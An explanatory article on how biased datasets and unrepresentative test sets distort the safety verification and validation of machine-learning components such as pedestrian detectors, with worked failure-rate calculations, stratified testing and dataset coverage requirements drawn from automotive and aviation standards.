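# How bias in machine-learning models undermines the safety verification and validation of AI systems

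## What verification, validation and bias mean for a learned system

Verification and validation are the checks that engineers make before they trust a system with people's safety. Verification checks that a system or component meets its specified requirements. Validation checks that the system, as specified, is safe and fit for its intended use. The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body, expresses these as two questions in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), "have we built it right?" and "have we built the right thing?" Engineers developed both practices for parts that people design and program line by line. Cars and medical devices now also contain parts that use machine learning, in which a computer derives the part's behaviour from examples. The evidence about such a part often comes from the same pool of examples,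 so if the pool is lopsided, engineers can end up with both a weak component and a reassuring test report.

### A written component and a learned one

Suppose engineers write a requirement that a van's powered sliding door must stay shut while the van moves faster than 5 km/h. A programmer implements this in the door's controller as a comparison between two numbers, and a reviewer checks whether the line is correct. A tester runs the controller at 4, 5 and 6 km/h and files the results under the requirement's number. Anyone can then follow the requirement to its code and tests and back again, which engineers call traceability. ISO 26262, the standard for faults in the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles, calls for evidence of this kind for each software component. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) lists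 this evidence as written safety requirements, verification of each unit, integration, and tests of the embedded software.

All of that is verification. Validation involves questioning whether 5 km/h was the right number, since a child can fall out of a van at walking pace. The IET gives a similar example, the rule that a vehicle shall not pass a red traffic light, which doesn't account for a broken light or a police officer waving traffic through. Conventional specifications therefore have gaps too, but when the system misbehaves, engineers can trace the failure back to the case that somebody forgot.

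Unlike the door controller, a pedestrian detector is a neural network, which must draw a box around every person in a camera image. Engineers can still set requirements for its external behavior, such as a maximum miss rate (the share of pedestrians present that it fails to detect), but they cannot write down the rule for recognizing a pedestrian from pixels. Instead they collect images, people mark the pedestrians in them, and a training procedure adjusts the network's parameters until its boxes match the marks. The US National Academies write in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) that "the specification for each learning component is a set of training examples." That specification is always incomplete. The National Academies point out that when an image lies between the training examples, safety depends on the network giving an answer that lies between theirs, which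 some algorithms do badly.

The loss function, the formula that scores errors during training, adds a little more specification. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) observe in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that a standard loss does not account for how dangerous each error is, although mistaking a person for road is far worse than mistaking a bus for a truck.

Code review is even less effective. Engineers can read the code, and the IET accepts that they can assure a learning algorithm against conventional standards, but none of that code describes pedestrians. The learned behaviour is encoded in the parameters, and nobody can check a parameter against a requirement. Abrecht and colleagues at Bosch conclude that evaluation is reduced to mostly statistical tests of a black box. This is a serious loss, because conventional standards never rely on testing alone.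 For continuously operating safety functions, the IET quotes permitted rates of dangerous failure from one in 100,000 hours down to one in a billion, and it thinks testing alone is unlikely to demonstrate such rates. Yet engineers have to rely mostly on testing for a learned component, and the tests consist of data.

### Datasets and the conditions of use

Developers normally divide their data into three parts. They use the training set to adjust the model's parameters, and the "validation set" to compare versions of the model and choose settings, such as when to stop training. They hold back the test set until the end to estimate how well the finished model performs on new cases.

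The validation set is used to tune a model and has nothing to do with validation in the safety sense, so "tuning set" is the better term. The confusion is common enough that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addressed it in a draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reported that the agency wants manufacturers to stop calling training and tuning "validation" in their submissions. ISO/PAS 8800, the road-vehicle specification for AI, has its own term, "AI system safety validation", according to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026). The IET calls the tuning set "verification data" and lets results on the test set feed back into tuning. A test set that has been used to choose the model no longer gives an independent measure of its quality.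 Under the FDA's stricter final guidance of 2024, as quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, test data are "never shown to the algorithm during training".

Engineers also need to define the system's operating conditions, which are the places, weather, users and situations they design it for. The car industry calls these the operational design domain, or ODD. The National Academies give the example of an automated driving feature designed only for freeways, in daytime and good weather. Such a description lists what can occur but not how often, and it omits most of what a camera would record. Abrecht and colleagues therefore separate the description in human terms (rain, junctions, cyclists) from the distribution of raw sensor data, which changes when somebody replaces the camera with a different one. A dataset can cover every condition in the description and still have a different distribution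 of sensor data from the one the system encounters in operation.

Engineers can use a test score to estimate performance in operation only if the test cases are independent and come from the same distribution as the cases the system will meet. Both conditions can easily fail. Successive frames from one drive look nearly the same, so a thousand frames may hold only a few independent observations. And a fleet that records in fine weather collects cases from a different distribution than it will meet in a wet winter.

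Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested the assumption with detectors for lidar, a laser scanner. They chose a cut-off for rejecting doubtful detections that kept the share of wrong detections among those accepted below a limit in one condition, then applied the same cut-off in another condition. When they counted every frame as independent, this share exceeded limits fixed in advance after moves into rain and to far distances. When they instead counted whole recordings, which is necessary because frames are dependent, neither of their two public datasets had enough recordings to show that any target limit was met.

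Safety engineers do not always want a representative random sample, because it contains hardly any of the rare events that do the most harm. Developers therefore often add those events on purpose.

### Three meanings of bias

Data bias is a systematic difference between a dataset and the conditions it should represent, such as when a fleet records mostly by day for a car that people will also drive at night. Model bias means that a model systematically errs more on some groups or conditions than on others, such as when a detector misses more pedestrians in the dark. Estimation bias is a systematic difference between the measured failure rate and the true rate in operation. A test set with too many daytime cases underestimates this detector's failure rate, by an amount that depends on how much the mix of day and night cases differs from that in operation and how much the detector's error rates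 differ between day and night.

The three often occur together, but they are distinct. A poor test set cannot change a finished model, only what engineers believe about it. The IET treats the three as one when it blames unwanted bias in a model on training "and/or test" data that lack diversity.

Each kind of bias can also occur without the others. Abrecht and colleagues mention that wheelchair users are rarer on the street than people on foot, and they call this imbalance a data bias. Under the definition above, a dataset that matches the street exactly has no data bias, even though it contains few wheelchair users. A detector trained on it may still do badly on them, because training lowers the average error and rare cases add little to an average. If the developers add thousands of wheelchair images to the training set, the dataset deliberately departs from the street, but the model bias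 probably shrinks (though performance on other cases may suffer, as Abrecht and colleagues warn). If they also add such images to the test set, the average miss rate they measure is no longer the average miss rate on the street. Wrong labels can bias the estimate even when the images match operation perfectly.

In public debate, bias mostly means unfair treatment of people by race, sex, age or disability. Model bias is the closest to this meaning. A detector that misses wheelchair users more often than other pedestrians puts them in more danger, which is both unfair and a safety defect. Data bias can cause such treatment, and estimation bias can hide it, because an average over all pedestrians barely changes when the detector performs badly on a small group. The FDA considers fairness and safety together. Its draft asks for evidence on whether a device benefits all relevant demographic groups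 similarly, to help ensure that devices remain safe and effective.

Much dangerous bias has nothing to do with protected groups. The National Academies report that models trained on images from particular MRI machines lose accuracy on images from others. A camera-based landing aid trained on flat runways with fresh markings might misjudge a sloping runway with worn paint, which would put everyone on board at the same risk. An audit that only compares error rates between groups of people can therefore pass an unsafe system, such as a detector that misses every pedestrian in fog.

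### From a gap in the data to a hazard

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards caused by insufficient specifications or insufficient performance, and leaves faults to ISO 26262. A detector that misses a pedestrian usually falls under ISO 21448, because its hardware and software may all be working exactly as built. Abrecht and colleagues extend the standard's cause-and-effect model by adding the source of the insufficiency, which they call a safety concern, at the start.

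For example, developers might train a pedestrian detector with few night scenes, which is the safety concern. The network then detects people poorly in low light, a functional insufficiency that has no effect in daylight. The triggering condition occurs when a person in dark clothes crosses an unlit road at night. The detector misses the person, which is an output insufficiency, and the car does not brake, which is the hazardous behaviour.

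The chain can stop before the end. A lidar may detect the person the camera missed. In an example from Abrecht and colleagues, a network misclassifies a road sign of a kind absent from its training data as a different sign that also requires drivers to stop, so the car stops anyway. They add that such luck is unreliable, because a wrong prediction becomes more likely as the network encounters more unfamiliar cases.

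Tracing the chain back to its source matters because the same wrong output can need different fixes. If a network misses a stop sign because somebody has placed an adversarial pattern in the scene, training on such patterns helps, but more night images would not. The order of work under ISO 21448 is another reason to find sources early. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes engineers first looking for insufficiencies and triggering conditions, and then planning verification and validation. A trigger that nobody thought of gets no test of its own, so it can be found only in the standard's separate evaluation of unknown scenarios or, later, in monitoring on the road.

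A 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how a perception error can contribute to a death. An Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road at night. According to the National Academies, its perception system switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, which delayed the braking. Their account does not trace the error to a shortage of night data, so it is unclear whether such a shortage contributed.

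A shortage of night scenes is only one source. Abrecht and colleagues list fourteen, in four groups. They refined an earlier list of nine in discussions with safety experts. They don't give figures for how often each source leads to failures.

| Group | Safety concern | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Open world | Limited specifiability of the operating conditions | Nobody can describe a road scene down to the pixel |
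| Open world | Insufficient coverage | A finite dataset misses parts of the operating conditions or holds too little of them |
| Open world | Shift over time | Seasons, ageing sensors and newcomers such as electric scooters change the input |
| Data preparation | Leakage | Nearly identical images sit in both the training and the test set |
| Data preparation | Poor labels | Wrong marks on images harm both training and evaluation |
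| Data preparation | Data biases | Imbalances and collection choices shape the network in ways that developers may overlook |
| Data preparation | Domain mismatch | A different camera, region or simulator yields data unlike those in operation |
| Network | Idiosyncrasies of model building | Choices of loss, architecture or emphasis in the data have side effects |
| Network | Uncertainty quantification | Confidence figures are often unreliable, more so on unfamiliar input |
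| Network | Brittleness | Small changes to an image cause large changes in the output |
| Network | Incomprehensibility | Engineers cannot follow how the network arrives at a prediction |
| Evaluation | Misalignment of intention, specification and implementation | What engineers want, what they write down and what the network does come apart |
| Evaluation | Safety-agnostic metrics | An average score counts a distant pedestrian and a near one alike |
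| Evaluation | Unknown predictions for rare cases | The data hold too few rare cases to show how the network handles them |

### The same gap in the model and in the test

Some of these concerns affect both training and testing. Abrecht and colleagues explain how domain mismatch does this. If the training data differ from the data encountered in operation, the network may fail to learn what it needs, and if the test data differ, testers cannot accurately estimate its performance in operation. Poor labels also cause both problems.

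Missing night scenes can also affect both the training data and the test data. Suppose a company records a hundred hours of driving, five of them at night, shuffles the recordings and sets a fifth aside for testing. The test set then holds about one hour of night driving. This is standard practice, and the test set closely resembles the training set, but both contain a smaller share of night driving than the system will meet on the road. The detector is weak at night because it had only about four hours of night driving to learn from. The one hour in the test set may contain only a handful of people crossing unlit roads, too few to establish the weakness or noticeably change the average score. If the gap had affected only the training data, a test with plenty of night driving would have exposed the weakness.

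The National Academies recommend that a separate team write its own data requirements and collect its own data for verification and validation. This helps to the extent that the second team covers conditions the first did not. If both teams drive the same routes at the same hours, for example, their data will have the same gaps despite being collected separately. The National Academies also acknowledge that some of the assumptions behind a learned component cannot be checked before deployment, including the assumption that the training data vary in all the important ways that unfamiliar cases will.

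## How an unrepresentative test set misstates the failure rate

A test set with too few night scenes understates the failure rate of a detector that is weak at night. Engineers can use a short formula to estimate this understatement and sometimes to correct it.

### The misstatement formula

Testers first divide the cases into slices, which are subsets that share a describable property, such as pedestrians at night. Each case belongs to exactly one slice. For a slice s, let pₛ be its share of the cases in operation, qₛ its share of the test set and rₛ the model's failure rate on it. The failure rate in operation is then Σ pₛrₛ, where Σ means adding up over all slices. The rate that testers can expect to measure is Σ qₛrₛ. The difference is the estimation bias:

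measured rate − operational rate = Σ (qₛ − pₛ) rₛ

The number of test cases does not appear in this formula, so a bigger test set with the same mix has the same bias. The measured failure rate is misleading only if the test mix differs from the mix in operation and the model is biased, meaning that it fails more often in some slices than in others.

An unrepresentative test set can make the measured failure rate too high or too low. The shares in any dataset add up to 100%, so if one slice is underrepresented, another is overrepresented, and the direction of the error depends on which of them the model handles worse. When developers draw the training and test data from the same pool, the model usually handles the scarce slice worse, because the same gap raises its failure rate, rₛ, and lowers its share of the test set, qₛ. The slices with the highest failure rates then tend to have a qₛ below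 their share in operation, pₛ, so the measured rate comes out too low. However, some scarce slices, such as empty motorways at dawn, may also be easy, and a test set that developers have filled with difficult cases overstates the failure rate.

Suppose that 90% of the pedestrians a car meets are common cases and 10% are rare ones, such as people in dark clothes on unlit roads. Its detector misses 1% of the common cases and 20% of the rare ones. The test set, however, contains 99% common cases and 1% rare ones.

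| | Common cases | Rare cases | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate in the slice | 1% | 20% | |
| Share in operation | 90% | 10% | 2.9% |
| Share in the test set | 99% | 1% | 1.19% |

If the safety requirement allows a miss rate of up to 2%, the detector passes a test that it should fail. Testers could not detect the problem from the usual margin of error. With 3,000 test cases, they would expect a result of about 1.19% plus or minus 0.4 percentage points, a range entirely below the limit. With 300,000 cases, the margin would be ten times narrower, but it would still be centered on the same incorrect rate.

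Engineers who test conventional safety systems have long had to state the assumption that their test cases have the same distribution as the system's operational profile, the mix of demands it meets in use. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) lists this among the conditions that IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, attaches to statistical testing. The others are independent tests, a reliable way to detect failures, more than 100 tests and no failures. An ordinary accuracy test of a classifier also depends on the test cases matching the operational profile, as *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) points out, and an unrepresentative test set does not match it.

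### Tests without a failure

Engineers expect a highly reliable system to have no failures in the final test, so they need a way to bound its failure rate from that result. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of passing all N independent tests is (1 − r)ᴺ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%, which is close to 3/N. Medical statisticians use this "rule of three" to bound the rate of complications that nobody has seen yet. The bound falls slowly as tests accumulate. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that it takes about three billion runs without a failure to show that the failure probability is at most one in a billion.

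The assumption that tests are independent also matters, and Salako and Zhao (2022) derive more cautious bounds for engineers who doubt it in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. With classifiers, developers can also adjust how readily the model raises an alarm. If they choose the setting after seeing which one produces no failures, the claimed failure rate becomes optimistic, as *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) notes.

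If another detector passes 3,000 tests without a miss, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1% on its miss rate. But if only 30 of those tests were rare cases, the miss rate on rare cases could be as high as 9.5%. If rare cases make up 10% of operation, they could contribute 0.95 percentage points to the overall miss rate. The 2,970 common cases have an upper bound of about 0.1% and could contribute another 0.09 points. The operational miss rate could therefore be as high as about 1%, ten times what the testers would have claimed. Each of the two bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong, so both hold with at least 90% confidence.

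A miss rate of 20% would almost certainly have produced at least one miss in these 30 cases. A miss rate of 5% would produce no misses in about one in five tests of this size, but it would still add half a percentage point to the operational rate.

Bishop and Povyakalo reach a similar bound without giving up any confidence. They wrote about protection systems that shut down nuclear reactors. For one such system, at Sizewell B in Britain, engineers ran 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim of at most one failure per 1,000. A clean record limits all the slice failure rates jointly, because a high rate in one slice leaves less room for failures in the others. The worst case that still fits the record puts all the remaining doubt on the slice with the largest operational share per test. With nₛ tests in slice s, the 95% upper bound is roughly

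3 × the largest value of pₛ/nₛ

For the detector, this is 3 × 0.1/30, or 1%, at the full 95% confidence. The calculation is equivalent to discarding tests until the mix of cases matches operation, which leaves 300 of the 3,000 tests, made up of the 30 rare cases and 270 of the common ones.

Bishop and Povyakalo also show how much a claimed failure rate can depend on one undertested class of demand. In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests across five classes, with only six tests in the smallest. If each class is as common in operation as in the test set, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. If the smallest class makes up 10.2% of demands instead of 0.2%, the bound rises about fortyfold, to 4%. Running 300 extra tests on that class beforehand would have limited the bound to 0.22%, and 300 extra tests on every class would have kept it at 0.1%.

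This makes the repair easy when testers can produce rare cases at will. The detector needs to pass 270 more rare cases without a failure, which is 9% more tests, to support the 0.1% bound. If engineers know only that no slice exceeds 10% of operation, they need 300 failure-free tests in every slice to make the same claim. Testers can easily repeat a simulated reactor fault 300 times, but a fleet could take a long time to record 300 independent encounters with people in dark clothes on unlit roads.

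### Reweighting and stratified testing

When a test does produce failures, testers can correct for the mix afterwards by weighting each case by pₛ/qₛ. In the first example, a test of 2,970 common cases and 30 rare ones should produce about 30 misses among the common cases and six among the rare ones. Each common case has a weight of 0.91 and each rare case a weight of 10, which gives the correct miss rate of 2.9%. Testers get the same answer if they measure the miss rate in each slice separately and average the results using the operational shares.

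Survey statisticians have used such weights for decades in the Hansen–Hurwitz and Horvitz–Thompson estimators. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) applies both estimators to language models for code. There, testers pick inputs likely to fail, then use the estimators to recover the operational failure rate from the skewed sample.

Reweighting removes the bias but makes the estimate less precise. With only 30 rare cases, one more or one fewer miss changes the estimate by a third of a percentage point. The 95% margin is about plus or minus 1.5 points, which gives a range of about 1.4% to 4.4%. The testers now know that they cannot claim a pass, but they still cannot tell whether the detector meets the 2% limit.

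Testers get a more precise estimate if they set the number of cases in each slice before testing, which statisticians call stratified testing. With 1,500 common and 1,500 rare cases, the margin of error shrinks to plus or minus 0.5 points, and the detector clearly fails. The raw miss rate in this test would be 10.5%, so the testers must still weight each slice by its share of cases in operation. The table compares ways of dividing 3,000 tests, and its last column is for a detector that passes every test.

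| Common cases | Rare cases | Margin on the weighted miss rate | Upper bound if no test fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,970 | 30 | ±1.5 points | 1.0% |
| 2,700 | 300 | ±0.6 points | 0.10% |
| 2,074 | 926 | ±0.5 points | 0.13% |
| 1,500 | 1,500 | ±0.5 points | 0.18% |

The best way to divide tests between the slices depends on their purpose. Testers who want to show a record with no failures should follow the operational shares, as in the second row. To measure a failure rate, they should test the rare slice more heavily, because failures are more common there and the results vary more. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021) similarly argues that only imitating operation is an inefficient way to test a reliable system, since most of the tests pass and provide little information.

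The third row uses Neyman allocation, which minimizes the margin by giving each slice tests in proportion to pₛ√(rₛ(1 − rₛ)). This requires knowing the failure rates that the test is supposed to find. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, consider Neyman allocation generally infeasible for monitoring a deployed model and allocate tests in proportion to operational share instead. In this example, an equal split does almost as well as it.

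Using the model's own scores, such as its uncertainty, to choose cases within each slice can save more labels. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro pick cases with a probability that depends on these scores, then correct for this with weights. On a standard set of handwritten digits, with 100 labelled cases, their method had about one-ninth of the mean squared error of random sampling. On breast-cancer data with 50 labels, selection by model score alone did slightly worse than random, but combining it with slices cut the squared error by about 40%. On another set of digits, selection by score alone did better than the combination. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, had earlier reported gains of up to ten times from slices based on predictions of where a model would do well. These methods all reduce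 the number of labels a test needs, but they sample from a pool that already represents operation, so they cannot add conditions that the pool lacks.

### Where the correction fails

The weights depend on the operational shares, which developers of a new product often have to guess. In the running example, the operational miss rate is 1% plus 0.19 points for every percentage point of rare cases. If engineers can say only that rare cases make up between 3% and 15% of encounters, the miss rate lies between about 1.6% and 3.9%, even if they know each slice's miss rate exactly. The detector exceeds the 2% limit once the share of rare cases rises above about 5.3%. This break-even share is useful because engineers may be able to argue that the true share is well above or below it without knowing the true share exactly.

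The share of inputs in each class also changes after release. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) proposes counting the inputs in each class during operation and pooling the counts from all running copies of a system, so that the estimate adjusts faster when use changes. For a car fleet, this would mean counting night-time encounters with pedestrians, and the count would be too low if it relied on the same detector that misses those pedestrians.

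Reweighting the test results cannot correct for a kind of case that the test set lacks entirely. If rare cases make up 10% of operation and the test set has none, the detector might miss all of them, and the operational miss rate could exceed 10%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem for AI agents, whose beta testers may set different tasks from later users. Its method puts an upper bound on the probability that the next task produces a kind of failure that testers have not yet seen. If the test tasks differ from those in operation, testers must know how probable each task is in operation relative to testing, and that ratio must have a ceiling. Testers can guarantee a ceiling of ten by drawing a tenth of their tasks from the operational distribution, if they have access to it.

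Reweighting can also fail without any visible sign, because it assumes that the test cases in a slice are as difficult as the operational ones. Suppose the 30 rare cases all come from lit junctions, where the detector misses 5%, while most people in dark clothes cross unlit roads, where it misses 20%. The weighted miss rate is then 1.4%, and the detector passes again. If r′ₛ is the failure rate on the test cases in a slice, the full formula has a second part:

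measured rate − operational rate = Σ (qₛ − pₛ) rₛ + Σ qₛ (r′ₛ − rₛ)

Weights remove only the first part of the error. Finer slices, such as lit and unlit roads, reduce the second part, but each slice then contains fewer cases, and someone has to think of the distinction. Testers therefore also need ways to find out which conditions their data contain and to discover slices that nobody has named.

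### Severity as a weight

The calculations so far treat every miss as equally harmful. If cₛ is the average harm from a failure in slice s, the expected harm per case is Σ pₛrₛcₛ, and the test misstates it by Σ (qₛ − pₛ) rₛcₛ. Suppose a miss on an unlit road does ten times as much harm as a miss in a common case, perhaps because drivers go faster there and brake later. In the running example, the test then understates the expected harm by a factor of seven, compared with 2.4 for the miss rate. With harm included, the Neyman rule would assign about four-fifths of the tests to the rare slice, up from less than a third.

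To set such weights, someone must decide how many bruises equal a death. The weights also treat harm as uniform within a slice, although a slice may include both near and distant pedestrians. Instead of using weights, aviation engineers usually set a maximum probability for each type of failure, which is lower when the effects are more severe.

### From a safety target to a sample size

Those aviation limits apply to an aircraft function, but developers measure a model by its errors on single images. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) shows how to convert one into the other, using the example of a camera system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. Pilots are supposed to see the sign themselves, so a missing alert counts as a minor failure. The safety assessment allows the learned component to miss a sign in at most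 two of every 10,000 taxi operations.

The system takes 12 images as it approaches a sign and confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six, so it fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. Pai treats the 12 results as independent, like tosses of a weighted coin, and calculates the chance of seven or more misses. This chance reaches the permitted two in 10,000 when the network misses the sign in 12.4% of images. Pai requires a miss rate of at most 10%.

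The gap between 10% and 12.4% determines how precise the test must be. Pai takes half of it, 1.2 percentage points, as the largest acceptable difference between the measured and the true miss rate, and allows a chance of one in 1,000 that the difference is larger. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent samples strays from its true value, then requires at least

ln(2/0.001) / (2 × 0.012²) ≈ 26,393

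independent images from a representative distribution. Pai calls this figure pessimistic, because the inequality holds whatever the distribution of the data. The usual normal approximation would require about 6,800 images for a network that misses 10%. Halving the acceptable difference quadruples either number.

Uneven performance across slices causes more trouble here than in a simple average. Suppose the network misses the sign in half the images during fog, and 5% of approaches are in fog. On the other approaches it misses the sign in 7.9% of images, so its average miss rate is the required 10%. In fog, however, it misses the sign in seven or more of the 12 images on about 39% of approaches. The system therefore fails to confirm the sign on almost 2% of all approaches, nearly a hundred times the permitted rate, even though the network meets its requirement and the test set may be representative.

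Pai concedes that successive images are not independent but argues that the independence assumption is only for setting the requirements. Testers must then check those requirements on realistic, dependent data, including the limit for a whole taxi operation. By the rule of three, they would need about 15,000 independent approaches without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is within the permitted limit. Pai also leaves out false alarms and assumes that the input distribution stays stable, so this is a first method for setting requirements and does not yet show that any system meets them.

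### Estimating performance by situation

The fog example suggests keeping a separate record for each condition. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a method that does this for learned components, using data from tests or operation. The data can come, for instance, from running a component in "shadow mode", where engineers record its outputs but the vehicle does not act on them. Engineers divide the operating conditions into situations, such as rain or no rain combined with day or night, and count successes and failures in each.

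CUBICS attaches an uncertainty to every estimate. With n cases in a situation, the uncertainty is 2/(n + 2), so it starts at one and shrinks as cases accumulate. The estimated success rate is (successes + 1)/(n + 2), which starts at one half. When it is uncertain which situation the system is in, CUBICS divides each observation among the possible situations according to their probabilities. If there is an 80% chance that a failure happened in rain and a 20% chance that it happened in dry weather, CUBICS adds 0.8 failures to the rain record and 0.2 to the dry one. It then combines the situations into an overall estimate, using separate estimates of how often each occurs.

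Herd and colleagues first simulated a detector with known failure rates in eight situations. After 5,000 cycles the estimates had converged toward the true rates, though they were more uncertain for the rare situations, which confirms that the arithmetic works when its assumptions hold. They then trained YOLOv12, an object detector, on BDD100K, a public collection of 100,000 driving images, and evaluated it on the 10,000 validation images.

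| Situation | People in the images | Estimated share detected | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pooled | 24,650 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 375 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The pooled figure hides the poor result in fog, where the detector found only five of 22 people. The upper end of a conventional 95% interval for that result is about 45%, still far below the average. But the 22 people may come from only a handful of images, which would make them weaker evidence than 22 independent cases. Herd and colleagues recommend either restricting use in such conditions or first collecting more data on them.

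The combined CUBICS estimate for people is 65.3%, the same as the pooled estimate, but its uncertainty is 21 times larger. Across the four object classes reported, the uncertainty is 15 to 25 times larger and the estimate never changes. The estimates match because the frequency of each situation came from the same dataset, which makes pₛ equal to qₛ in the misstatement formula. CUBICS can use better frequencies from another source, but it does not correct an unrepresentative test set until engineers supply them.

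Situations with few test cases are also vulnerable to sorting errors. Herd and colleagues deliberately moved clear-day results into the fog record and found that even small amounts visibly raised the estimated detection rate in fog. Moving 1% of the clear-day cases would add 42 cases to the 22 fog cases and raise the estimate from 25% to about 50%. The researchers conclude that such errors mainly blur the differences between situations and do not create false confidence. By their own formula, however, the uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.03 while the estimate doubled.

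The method also weights all misses equally, whether the missed object is near or far, and assumes a constant failure rate within each situation. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that failures may cluster in conditions their slices don't separate, such as dark clothing at night. Finer slices would help, but each added yes-or-no condition doubles the number of situations. Ten such conditions make 1,024 situations, most of which would contain few cases or none.

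## Checking whether the data cover the operating conditions

Engineers need a written list of what the dataset should contain before they can tell which slices are empty and which of those matter. They derive this list from the operating conditions, and any errors or omissions in it weaken every later check.

### From operating conditions to data requirements

Engineers begin with the factors that could affect the component and divide each one into levels. A short list for a pedestrian detector might be:

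| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Weather | clear, rain, fog, snow |
| Light | day, dusk or dawn, lit night, unlit night |
| Road user | adult on foot, child, cyclist, wheelchair user |
| Distance | under 10 m, 10–30 m, 30–60 m, over 60 m |
| Camera lens | clean, wet, dusty, partly covered |

Engineers have to decide which problems with a camera lens belong to normal operation. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, count a fly on the lens among the operating conditions and a cracked lens among system failures. Engineers identify conditions like the crack by reviewing the system's architecture, and they usually have to create them artificially because collecting examples on the road would be costly or unsafe.

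Next, engineers decide which combinations of levels need cases, and how many. They exclude combinations that cannot occur and may ask for more cases where a miss would do the most harm. The number depends on the claim they want to support. By the rule of three, 300 independent encounters without a miss support the claim, with about 95% confidence, that the miss rate is at most 1%. A requirement might read "at least 300 encounters with wheelchair users on unlit roads, no two from the same recording".

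Engineers then link this requirement to the safety requirement it serves and to the version of the dataset that meets it. They specify the version because datasets change. If somebody deletes recordings for privacy reasons, the count may drop to 280, and test results from the old version no longer support the claim about the new one.

Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023), in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, interviewed ten people who work on safety-critical machine learning, mostly for cars and telecommunications. Six described a lack of requirements for data variety or of criteria for completeness. One recalled a requirement to collect data in varying weather and asked, "What does that mean?" Another wondered whether a good measure of variety exists. Four reported a lack of guidelines for choosing data, and the choice can rest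 on unwritten habits.

Heyn and colleagues also found that companies sometimes base the operating conditions on the data they already have, instead of defining the conditions first and collecting data to match. A company that does this will always find that its data cover the operating conditions, which is acceptable only if the product cannot operate outside them. Ten interviews cannot show how common these problems are, and they took place before ISO/PAS 8800 was published.

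### The dataset lifecycle

Under ISO/PAS 8800, engineers specify, build and check a dataset much as they would software. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil et al., 2025) describes the dataset lifecycle in six stages. Engineers write the requirements, design the dataset, and implement it by collecting and labelling data. They then verify that the dataset meets the requirements, validate that it suits its intended use, and maintain it as conditions change.

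During the first three stages, engineers also use conventional hazard analysis to look for gaps. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), for example, a team applies guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of the plan. When the team applies "no" to pedestrians at night, it asks what would happen if the dataset had none.

Researchers at the chip maker Qualcomm illustrate verification with a network that assigns every pixel in an image to a class such as road or pedestrian. One requirement is to have at least 10,000 training and tuning images, all annotated. A dataset with 11,000 annotated images passes and one with 9,000 fails. A dataset of 11,000 images with only 9,500 annotated also fails, which alerts the team that 1,500 images missed labelling. Another requirement allows at most 70% of a labelled pedestrian to be hidden. Testers try values just below, at and just above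 the limit, and they also reject a sample at exactly 70% if someone determined the figure incorrectly.

Such checks are easy to automate and catch real mistakes in the process, but they show very little about coverage. Ten thousand images of empty roads at noon would meet the first requirement. Another example from Abbaspour and colleagues requires at least 2,200 real frames in the test set, which a camera recording 30 frames a second captures in about 73 seconds. Reviewers are supposed to confirm that 10,000 images are enough for the operating conditions, but the worked case includes no calculation to support this. The limit on hidden pedestrians even removes difficult cases, since a child stepping out from behind a parked van may be more than 70% hidden when the car should start braking.

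In the worked case, validation comes closer to checking whether the data cover the operating conditions. Experts guess which errors are likely, such as a network mistaking shadows for obstacles, and engineers add simulated scenes of that kind to the test set. The added scenes cover only the errors that the experts think of.

Abbaspour and colleagues also reviewed the documentation of public driving datasets. For three widely used ones, KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, they found explicit evidence of correctness and traceability but only partial evidence of completeness and representativeness. None of the three datasets has explicit coverage targets in its documentation. Developers who reuse such a dataset have to determine for themselves what it covers.

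### Two purposes for one test set

A dataset covers the operating conditions if it contains enough cases of each relevant combination. It represents them if the combinations occur in the same proportions as in operation. Adding rare cases to improve coverage can therefore make a test set less representative. Authors use these terms inconsistently, and some include correct proportions under "completeness".

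Suppose one in 100,000 encounters with pedestrians involves a wheelchair user on an unlit road in the rain. A representative dataset would need about 30 million encounters to include 300 of these. Developers will instead search for such encounters or stage them. If they put 300 into a test set of 100,000 encounters, these cases will be 300 times as common in the test set as in operation, so the unweighted average of the test results will be a biased estimate of performance in operation.

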